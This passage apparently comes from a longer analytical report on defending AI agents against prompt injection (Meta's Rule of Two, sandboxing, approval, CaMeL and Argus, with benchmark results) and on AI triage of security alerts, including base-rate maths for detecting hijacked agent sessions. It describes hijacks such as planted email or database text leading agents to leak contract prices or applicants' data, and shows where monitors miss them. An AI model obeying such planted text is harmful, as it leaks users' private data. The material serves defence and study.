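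Willison welcomed the rule but later updated *New prompt injection papers* to object that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. For example, Cline's triage agent had permissions narrow enough that a developer could have concluded it lacked B, but it shared a cache with the release job. To apply the rule correctly, Cline would have had to count everything the agent could reach indirectly.

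### Isolation and approval

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. In Meta's example, a research assistant's browser runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, without the user's logins or private files. A malicious page may hijack the assistant, but the attacker can steal little. Cline could have isolated its triage agent by giving it a separate cache.

A sandbox does not prevent an agent from misusing the actions it permits. Tallam and Miller (2025), of the security start-up SentinelAI, point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if an agent may send mail, a hijacker can have it put stolen data in a plausible email. They suggest matching the checks to the possible damage. Listing calendar events would need only a basic check of where the data came from. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted content had influenced the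 action. Sending mail or money would need full checks and strong authentication by a person.

Approval works only if the person can tell what they are approving. A request to approve sending the stolen prices should show the real recipient and the full message, taken directly from the pending tool call. If the hijacked agent writes the request instead, it may describe the theft as a routine reply to a supplier.

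### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, allows an agent to work with untrusted text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

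First, a "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. This model never receives the notes. A second, "quarantined" model reads them and extracts the two items, but it has no tools. If the notes contain instructions to delete every file, the program has no step that can carry them out.

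Willison had proposed this division in 2023, but planted text in the notes could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL guards against this with an interpreter, the software that runs the program. The interpreter gives each value labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the notes inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the address came from untrusted notes and is not already on a trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user before sending the document.

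The table gives results for CaMeL on AgentDojo and on MultiAgentDojo, a version that divides each job among several agents. The AgentDojo figures are CaMeL's published results, which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote in *Indirect Prompt Injections* because they could not fully reproduce them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built MultiAgentDojo and ran CaMeL on each agent separately. Their co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped design CaMeL.

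| Test and model | Harmless tasks completed: without CaMeL → with it | Attacks that succeeded: without CaMeL → with it | Reported by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.0% → 53.6% | 57.7% → 0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| MultiAgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
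| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0% → 0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but its 0% attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% by having a language model remove suspicious text from each tool's output. Their agent still completed 74% of harmless tasks, and they concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, since rewording the planted text cannot add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written.

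Performance drops mainly because the privileged model must write the program before seeing any data. If the manager tells her assistant to do what Anna's email asks, the privileged model cannot read the email first, whereas an ordinary agent would read it and then choose its next step. Stronger models tend to be better at writing programs that allow for different possibilities. GPT-5.5 lost about 13 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo, compared with 40 for GPT-4.1. But on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and the newer Claude Fable 5 lost 21. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the policies on where data may go. Those policies would probably have blocked additional harmless tasks.

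### The poisoned email under two designs

The purchasing manager's assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule because it reads mail from strangers, searches her mailbox and sends messages. The company could remove any one of them.

Limiting the agent to mail from trusted senders would keep out the stranger's message, but a purchasing manager needs to hear from new suppliers. Removing the agent's access to private data would make it useless, since her mailbox is private. The practical choice is to let it read everything but require her approval before it emails anyone who isn't a known contact. It could still find the contract prices, but it could not email them to the stranger unless she approved the draft. The company would also have to block outside images and links in the agent's answers, or the prices could leak through them, as data did in EchoLeak.

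With CaMeL, the manager's request for a summary might produce a program like this:

```
messages = read_messages(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", messages)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The program does not search contracts or send email, and the stranger's text cannot add either action. CaMeL therefore stops the attack one step earlier than the Rule of Two does, without any input from the manager.

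Neither design guarantees an accurate summary. Planted text could still make the quarantined model leave out an urgent email or add a false instruction, such as a request to forward a file, that the manager might follow herself. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response.

A broader request weakens both designs. If the manager asks her assistant to answer suppliers' questions, CaMeL's program has to include searching and sending. An attacker who has taken over a known supplier's mailbox writes from a trusted address, so a rule based on recipients alone would let the reply through. CaMeL could still stop the assistant from sending one supplier's prices to another if each contract carried a label listing who may read it. The company would have to create those labels and keep them correct.

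### The reply from the monitoring side

Supporters of monitoring answer that companies buy agents to do work that needs broad access. An assistant that cannot send mail saves its user less time, and with CaMeL, GPT-4.1 failed more than half of the harmless tasks it had completed without CaMeL. A company may switch off limits that make its agents this much less useful. Meta acknowledges that its rule will not fit some popular uses, such as background jobs with nobody present to approve actions.

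Agents also accumulate permissions they no longer need, for example when a developer adds a tool for one project and forgets to remove it. CaMeL needs a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They recommend keeping the rules in one shared system, which would make mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to update the rules.

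People approve requests by habit, especially when nearly all of them are harmless. If an assistant asks its user to approve 40 emails a day and an attacker hijacks it once in 200 days, only one request in 8,000 will be malicious. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged. Some users turn approval requests off altogether.

Limits can fail even when every agent follows them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator included the resulting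 summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated that instruction as a trusted request from its user and emailed the details to the outside address.

They fixed this by passing untrusted data between agents separately from instructions, and no attack in their tests succeeded after that. With most models, the agents completed slightly fewer tasks after the fix. The original failure is still a warning to companies that connect agents from different suppliers, because protecting each agent separately did not protect the whole system.

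CaMeL did much worse when Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested it with GPT-5.1 on an agent that ran real shell commands, in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. It stopped 54.8% of attacks and reduced completed tasks from 98.4% to 77.0%. The test was partly unfair to CaMeL because in 15 of the 126 attack scenarios, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL assumes to be trustworthy. Kashyap and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, Argus. But those 15 scenarios cannot account for most of the failures. A shell is probably hard for CaMeL to control because a single tool can read files, change them and send them out.

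*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checked an agent's shell commands against a policy drawn only from the user's request. It hardly changed the success rate of attacks. A different privilege control, Progent, cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% with three of the four models measured. Both controls were adapted for the test, so the results are a poor guide to the original systems but more relevant to a company that plans to build its own version.

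A detector misses attacks partly by chance, but a gap in a fixed rule may let the same attack through every time, so an attacker who finds the gap does not need 20 attempts. If the company keeps no record of what its agents do within their permissions, it may not learn of the gap until the stolen data turns up elsewhere.

### How limits and monitoring help each other

Most people on both sides want to combine limits with detection. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not settle which actions an agent may take. This is a reason both to restrict the agent's permissions and to check how it uses them. Meta hopes that agents built for monitoring will eventually take over some of the approvals its rule requires.

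Argus combines detection with limits on what the agent can do. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and compares what the agent's programs do with the user's request. When a program does something that does not fit the request, Argus stops it and lets the agent find another way to finish its task. Task completion fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across four models, but 38.9% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.1. Kashyap and colleagues found that Argus was most effective against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials, and less effective against those that resembled ordinary file reads, searches and web requests.

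A narrow role also makes an agent's baseline easier to learn. If Cline's triage agent had been limited to reading issues and adding labels, any attempt to run a shell command would clearly have warranted an alert, even on the agent's first day.

Limits can also give a detector more time. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and the failures may reveal an early attempt. If fixed rules block the first ten attempts, a detector with an independent one-in-three chance of noticing each attempt has a 98% chance of noticing at least one. The SOC could then find the planted text and remove it before the attacker discovers a gap in the rules.

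## The case for handing alert triage to AI, and what it does to analysts' workload

Monitors and fixed limits on agents both produce alerts, and many SOCs already receive more than their staff can examine. Supporters of AI triage would have a language model read each alert first and look up its background. The model would then close the alerts it classifies as harmless and pass the rest to a person.

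### More alerts than people can read

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS paper, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours a day, which would require 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. A SOC of typical size, with ten people working 40-hour weeks, would have about 46 seconds per alert, even if its staff did nothing else.

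Fuchs also writes that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. He cites the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's published report on that survey contains neither figure. TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper, which uses the company's AI platform as its example, so both figures need better support. Crowley does report that SOCs named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge. The survey is less encouraging about AI as a remedy, since two of the three kinds of AI tool it covered ranked last of all technologies for user satisfaction.

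*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that 14 of 20 surveyed practitioners agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them".

Most of those alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one company sold a folding table whose name matched a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. Another SOC investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. An analyst needs knowledge of the business to dismiss such an alarm, and an AI system that takes over the analyst's job would need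 the same information.

A long run of false alarms also makes people slower to believe a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

AI triage should be compared with what real analysts achieve. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked which ones indicated a security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could seldom give a correct reason. Twelve people are too few for a precise error rate, but the study suggests that analysts leave a poor record of why they closed an alert.

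### Every alert, at any hour

A language model can read alerts much faster than a person. Zhao and colleagues put the usual delay at three to five seconds per alert, so one system could process 4,500 alerts in about four to six hours. If the queue doubles overnight, the SOC can run a second copy without calling anyone in. The last alert of the night gets the same checks as the first, and the model can write down its reasons for each verdict.

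However, because a model is consistent, it may close every alert of a kind it misjudges, whereas tired analysts miss only some of them.

The argument for reading every alert is especially strong for hijacked agents, because a detector may well rate their permitted actions as low severity, and busy SOCs often leave low-severity alerts unread. For example, an alert about one short email from the purchasing manager's AI assistant to a new address would probably go unread.

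Intezer, which sells AI triage, used its own product to investigate more than 25 million customer alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer estimates that, in an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year, this amounts to about 50 real threats, or one a week, that a SOC would never have investigated.

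In an article about the report, the security news site The Hacker News gets 54 threats by taking 1% of all 450,000 alerts, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The estimate makes sense only as 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents. On these figures, the other 99% of incidents came from alerts with higher severity labels, which a conventional SOC would have read first. The labels therefore work fairly well, and the benefit of reading the lower-severity alerts depends on how serious the 1% of incidents among them are. An organisation with 5,400 confirmed incidents a year would have about 15 a day, so many of them must be far less serious than a breach.

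More worryingly, Intezer's 82,000 scans of computer memory found 2,600 active infections, and in 51% of these the EDR software had already reported the threat as dealt with. This is a good reason to check closed cases, but it is weaker evidence for having a language model read alerts, because memory scans found the infections.

### From alert to verdict

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a triage process in version 9.5 of the company's security software. A SOC manager first chooses the model, the detection rules it will cover and the confidence it needs to close an alert. One of these rules might raise an alert whenever an AI assistant emails an address for the first time.

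1. The software collects the alert's details, related alerts, how often the rule has fired and how analysts resolved earlier cases.
2. A language model classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. It adds a note with its confidence and reasons, and analysts can open a record of what it read.
3. If the verdict is "false positive" and the confidence is above the threshold, the software can close the alert. This setting is off until the SOC turns it on.
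4. A second tool, Attack Discovery, groups related alerts from those still open, searches the raw logs for further activity and writes an account of the suspected attack.
5. An analyst reads the account and decides what to do. If the search found activity that no rule covers, the software can draft a new rule, which an analyst must approve.

For the hijacked mail assistant, the information collected in the first step does not include the manager's request or the stranger's email. The history may also hold dozens of similar alerts that analysts rightly closed, because the manager deals with new suppliers all the time. A model with only this evidence could reasonably decide that the alert was harmless, and the theft would go unnoticed. Attack Discovery can search the raw logs, but if the SOC uses it only on open alerts, it will never examine this alert once closed. A SOC that wants to catch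 hijackings should therefore attach the agent trace to the alert before the model gives its verdict.

The closing threshold is a question of cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $C_r$ the cost of having a person review it, and $C_m$ the cost of missing a real attack. Closing the alert unread is cheaper on average when

$$p < \frac{C_r}{C_m}$$

If a ten-minute review costs £10 and a missed attack costs £50,000, the SOC should close an alert unread only when the chance that it is real is below 1 in 5,000, so the model would need to be more than 99.98% confident that it is a false alarm. Closing an alert at 97% confidence would save £10 but cost an average of £1,500 in missed attacks.

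This calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is an accurate probability. The model generates this number as part of its output, and alerts marked 97% likely to be harmless may not be harmless 97 times in 100. Elastic advises SOCs to begin with notes only and compare them with their analysts' decisions. They can then turn on automatic closing one rule at a time.

### Time, accuracy, queue length and fatigue

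A vendor that promises to reduce workload may mean that each alert takes less time, that verdicts are more accurate, that fewer alerts reach a person, or that analysts are less tired. One of these can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. For example, an assistant that halves the time per alert still leaves analysts the same number to read.

Microsoft ran some of the first randomised trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked participants to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and choose a response. Half of them could use Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts. One trial tested 147 security professionals in the winter of 2023–24, according to Microsoft (2024).

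Microsoft also studied customers' live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses records of 95,522 incidents to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not.

In *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes its test of a product that investigates alerts on its own. The 148 participants worked through two alerts, one about public access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. Some worked by hand and others had the AI analyst. Its maker, Dropzone AI, benefits from a good result.

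The most informative trial so far studied how analysts triage suspicious emails reported by employees. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, tested a Microsoft product with 167 outside security analysts. Each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. One group worked unaided. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had set it.

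| Evidence | Time | Accuracy | Alerts reaching a person | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, laboratory trials | 23% less per task | Professionals 7% more accurate overall | Not measured | Participants rated their own effort |
| Bono and colleagues, live operations | 30% less per incident, in the third month only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cloud Security Alliance, two alerts | 45% and 61% faster | 97% against 68%, and 85% against 63% | Not measured | Indirect signs only |
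| Bono, phishing trial | No significant saving over the whole queue | Depends on the agent's own accuracy | 5 of 25 emails, if the agent closes the rest | Not measured |
| The Hacker News, on Intezer's customers | Median under a minute for the AI | 98% | Under 2% | Not measured |

The live study measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident until someone marked it as resolved. Before adoption, this averaged about an hour, so a 30% reduction would save about 17 minutes. However, there was no clear difference in the first two months, and the third month's result only just reached statistical significance. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that a SOC may have bought Copilot because its budget had grown, in which case extra staff could explain part of the saving. The organisations that expected to benefit most were also the most likely to buy it.

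Resolving incidents faster is no benefit if analysts close real attacks. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) found that Copilot adopters reopened incidents less often. This is some reassurance about quality, but the comparison is again observational, and the reopening rate leaves out attacks that a SOC closes by mistake and never notices.

Intezer's 98% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because so few alerts are real. If an organisation gets 450,000 alerts a year and 5,400 are real, a program that closed every alert would be right 98.8% of the time but miss every attack. At 98% accuracy, that organisation would get 9,000 wrong verdicts a year. Neither Schonberg nor The Hacker News says how many of Intezer's errors were missed attacks and how many were needless escalations.

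By contrast, Intezer's escalation rate would greatly reduce analysts' workload if it held elsewhere. The organisation in its example has about 1,230 alerts a day. Escalating 2% of them would leave about 25 for people, or roughly four hours of work at ten minutes each. No other result in the table shows a reduction nearly as large. But the rate comes from the vendor's own customers, and it counts as a success only if the alerts the AI closed were harmless.

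Nobody measured fatigue directly. Microsoft reported that in its trial with professionals, between 85% and 93% of Copilot users said it reduced their effort, improved their work or made them more productive. They had used it for a single test session, so their answers do not show how they would feel after months of night shifts.

The Cloud Security Alliance looked for signs of fatigue by counting how many of its seven criteria for a good investigation each participant addressed. Between the first alert and the second, this score fell by 29% for people working by hand and by 16% for those using Dropzone. Participants' descriptions of their steps became 27% shorter without the AI and 7% longer with it.

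The two alerts concerned different systems, so the second may have been harder to investigate. A harder alert would not explain why the drop was smaller with AI, but Dropzone may have been better suited to the login case. Longer notes are also weak evidence of alertness when an AI has supplied much of the material. A better test would follow analysts through whole shifts over several months, including nights, and give them the same mix of alerts early and late in each shift.

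### Wrongly closed alerts and over-reliance

The main result of Bono's phishing trial is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but nearly all of that gain depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, but only 11 of those were malicious. In Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples, its precision and recall were about 80%. At that level, with one email in five malicious, the gain was 3.1 times. The second assumption is that nobody looks at the emails the agent clears. Skipping those emails accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. When analysts with the agent judged the whole queue, they took 11% less time than the unaided group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

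Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to measure how people responded. In each queue, one malicious email carried a false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation. Unaided analysts missed 17% of these emails, but analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46%. Some analysts over-relied on the agent, accepting its verdict on attacks they could have recognised themselves.

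Having people recheck emails the agent has cleared seems worthwhile based on Bono's own numbers, although he concludes that there is little point because people mostly agree with the agent anyway. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent has 80% recall, so it flags 80 and clears 20.

| Arrangement | Malicious emails that analysts find | Time |
|---|---:|---|
| Analysts judge everything without the agent | About 80 | Baseline |
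| Analysts read only the 80 flagged emails | About 70 | Much less |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | About 81 | No significant saving |

Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails the agent had flagged, or 70, and caught 54% of those it had wrongly cleared, or 11 more. Closing the cleared emails unread therefore saves a great deal of time but misses the attacks that a second reader would have caught. The gap of about ten between the first two rows was not statistically significant in the trial, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. People may also find the agent's real mistakes harder to spot than Bono's artificial ones.

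A SOC could keep most of the time saving by having analysts review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. They would then judge the alerts as the unaided group did. This would not catch mistakes outside the sample, but it would show how often the AI was wrong and which detection rules were responsible.

The trial found no similar over-reliance on the agent's "malicious" verdicts. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of analysts accepted its verdict, but 48% of the unaided group made the same mistake. Participants earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so they had good reason to err on the side of suspicion. Even so, human approval is a weak safeguard if analysts approve about half of the agent's false alarms.

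### When checking replaces triage

Handing over triage creates the new job of making sure the AI is right. Suppose a SOC wants evidence that fewer than 1 in 5,000 of its automatically closed alerts are real attacks. If analysts examine a random sample of $n$ closed alerts and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The analysts would need to check 15,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for a team of ten. The check would also work only if the analysts never missed an attack, which neither Bono nor Moosmann and colleagues found to be true. If the SOC turned on automatic closing one rule at a time, as Elastic recommends, it would need separate evidence for each rule. A new model or a major change in the company's systems would make the old results less reliable.

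Most SOCs will accept the greater uncertainty of a smaller sample. This is reasonable for an old rule that flags outdated software, because a missed alert rarely causes immediate harm. It is much riskier for a rule that monitors agents with access to contracts or payments. Elastic advises SOCs to track missed attacks more closely than queue length, a useful warning because queue length is much easier to measure.

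Good explanations could help analysts check verdicts faster. Zhao and colleagues trained models to give three to five short points of evidence for each verdict instead of a long chain of reasoning. This reduced the delay by 41%, and the models graded risk correctly in 94% of tests. An analyst can read such a list in seconds, but it leaves out evidence the model gave little weight, possibly including the planted email.

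Full summaries have the same problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and were easier to read.

Analysts seem to want evidence more than verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations around the clock, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries involved understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% asked for help with writing or editing text. The analysts kept the decision on each alert for themselves. They preferred evidence and context that supported their own judgement, according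 to the *AI cybersecurity study* by CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers ran the project.

The eSentire study provides little evidence about whether AI triage would work. GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, so it could not have investigated an alert by itself. Analysts averaged about seven queries each a month, and a few enthusiasts made a large share of them. Singh and colleagues studied what analysts asked, but did not measure whether the analysts' workload fell.

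Many SOCs still have no agreed way to check AI output. In his 2026 survey, Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. He warns of analysts who produce results they cannot verify, and argues that the greatest risk comes from an analyst who trusts the tool. A SOC without an agreed way to check may appear to save time while leaving each analyst to decide how much checking is enough.

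### Learning the job without the routine work

New analysts learn by triaging alerts. After a few hundred harmless ones, they know what normal activity looks like, such as month-end in the accounts department, and can recognise an alert that does not fit. If AI handles all the routine alerts, new analysts may get only the hard cases, without the experience they need to judge them. Experienced analysts could also lose practice, even though the SOC would depend on them whenever the AI failed.

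Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people, mostly non-experts, look for phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a language model. The help led to fewer false alarms in the phishing task and fewer missed attacks in the intrusion task. Participants also did better when they later worked alone, which suggests they had learned from the model.

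In this short experiment, people worked through each case alongside the AI. Analysts who never see the alerts that AI closes don't get this chance to learn. The experiment therefore supports using AI to teach analysts, but it doesn't show how years of automatic closing would affect their skill. A SOC could reduce the risk of skill loss by having junior staff judge the random samples of closed alerts before they see the AI's verdict, since someone has to check those samples anyway.

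AI triage may also help SOCs keep their staff. Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 26% of respondents named meaningful work as the most effective way to keep employees, while 14% named money. If AI took over the repetitive alerts, analysts could spend more time on threat hunting and improving detection rules. But a manager could just as easily cut the team, or have analysts spend the saved hours checking AI notes, which may be as tedious.

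### Protecting the AI that reads the logs

Text from outsiders can mislead an AI that reads logs and alerts. The security advisory firm IANS recommends several defences against this in *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026).

The most important safeguard is to separate reading from acting. An AI that reads logs should have read-only access and be unable to change user accounts, network settings or live systems. It should also have its own identity with only the permissions it needs, instead of borrowing an analyst's account. Recording the AI's actions separately from people's lets the SOC work out later who did what. A person should approve any change that could cause serious damage. IANS also advises companies to list every source that outsiders can write to, including support tickets and error reports, and to restrict what an AI may do after reading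 them.

Automatic closing is hard to reconcile with read-only access, because marking an alert as harmless can stop anyone from investigating an attack, even though it changes no server or password. A SOC should therefore treat closing alerts as a separate permission. The model could recommend closing an alert, and a separate program with fixed rules could check whether that type of alert may be closed.

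An analyst should decide whether to close an alert about possible agent hijacking. To judge the alert properly, the AI model would need to read the agent trace, which may contain the attacker's instructions. The model can still collect the user's request, the tool calls and the messages the agent read.

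## How many of the alerts are false

If analysts have to judge every hijacking alert themselves, the SOC needs to know how many will be false. That depends on the detector, but even more on how rare hijackings are.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test would find 99 of the 100 sick people but would also come back positive for about 10,000 healthy ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

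Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If the records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, two events a day are attacks. Even a detector that caught both would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of all alarms would be real.

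In the precision formula, $\pi R/(\pi R + (1-\pi)F)$, $\pi$ is prevalence, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate. The relation is easier to reason with as a ratio of real alerts to false ones:

$$\frac{\text{real alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The detector affects only the last term, $R/F$, which is how many times more likely it is to flag a hijacked session than a harmless one. If a detector already catches 77% of attacks, catching all the rest would raise this ratio by about 30%, while halving its false positive rate would double it. This is why Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor.

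He acknowledged that his attack frequencies were assumptions. His limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to small groups of log records, and an agent session is a much larger unit, so the limit for sessions is different.

### Ten thousand agent sessions

Abbasi and colleagues measured $R$ and $F$ for several detectors of hijacked agents. One is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, whose inputs are counts of the tools an agent called and ten other features, such as session length. It has an AUC of 0.879, and at its alert threshold it flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones.

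Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day. This is realistic for a large company. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber that processes slightly more.

| Share of sessions hijacked | Hijacked sessions | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | False positive rate at which half the alerts are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,000 | 771 | 1,728 | 31% | 8.6% |
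| 2% | 200 | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 77 | 1,901 | 3.9% | 0.78% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 1,918 | 0.4% | 0.077% |

If 2% of sessions were hijacked, analysts would get about 12 false alerts for every real one, and at 0.1% they would get about 250. Hijackings are probably even rarer at many companies. If a company with 10,000 sessions a day had one hijacking every 200 days, this detector would raise about half a million false alerts for each hijacking it caught.

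The last column comes from setting precision to one half in the formula and solving for $F$:

$$F=\frac{\pi R}{1-\pi}$$

The logistic regression's false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 12 at a prevalence of 2%, and by a factor of about 250 at 0.1%.

Triaging the 2,036 alerts in the 2% row at ten minutes each would take 339 hours, or 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports that a full investigation takes 75 minutes on average, based on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals. At that rate, the SOC would need 318 analysts. Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned the survey. The company's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* estimates that AI saves about 25 of the 75 minutes, in which case the SOC would still need 212 analysts for one detector. Two in five survey respondents had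 switched off a rule that produced too many alerts, or had considered it.

If half of the alerts were real, a prevalence of 2% would produce 308 alerts, which would take 51 hours to triage. A prevalence of 0.1% would produce about 15, which one analyst could triage in under three hours.

Half is only a rough target. Axelsson based it on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments with security staff. He thought most people would already have lost faith in a system with that many false alarms. But some SOC analysts keep examining alarms even though they believe 99% of them are false.

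Reading mostly false alerts can also be worth the cost. If a review costs £10 and a missed attack £50,000, as in the earlier triage example, reading every alert pays off when more than one in 5,000 is real. The logistic regression's alerts would be real more often than that even if attackers hijacked only one session in 20,000. A SOC with ten staff would run out of reviewers long before the reviews stopped being worth their cost.

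### Where the test sessions came from

The logistic regression's 77.1% and 19.2% come from AgentDrift, a collection of artificial sessions that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) also used to train DriftNet. They had a Llama model write 4,000 harmless sessions, 5,536 hijacked ones, 1,500 in which the agent resisted an attack, and 1,500 harmless look-alikes. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. A look-alike might show the agent handling a genuine security warning, or include an audit address that belongs to the user's own organisation.

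Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked the labels with software, with a language model and by hand. The language model misclassified the look-alikes, so a SOC that uses one to judge similar cases may see similar mistakes. They estimated from the hand check of about 1,200 sessions that 99.6% of the labels were correct.

In the same study, recall depended heavily on the type of hijacking. A simple classifier caught 88% of cases in which every step after the planted text served the attacker, 23% of those in which the agent continued its task before obeying the text, and 8% of those in which it obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to its task. A detector's overall recall therefore depends on the proportion of each type in its test set.

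The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless sessions in the same way. Abbasi and colleagues found that the logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of look-alikes. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if none of the harmless sessions were look-alikes and 3.9% if all of them were. The 7.6% in the table was calculated using the test set's share of look-alikes, which is 27% of harmless sessions, and the share in a real company is unknown.

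### What eleven evaluations left out

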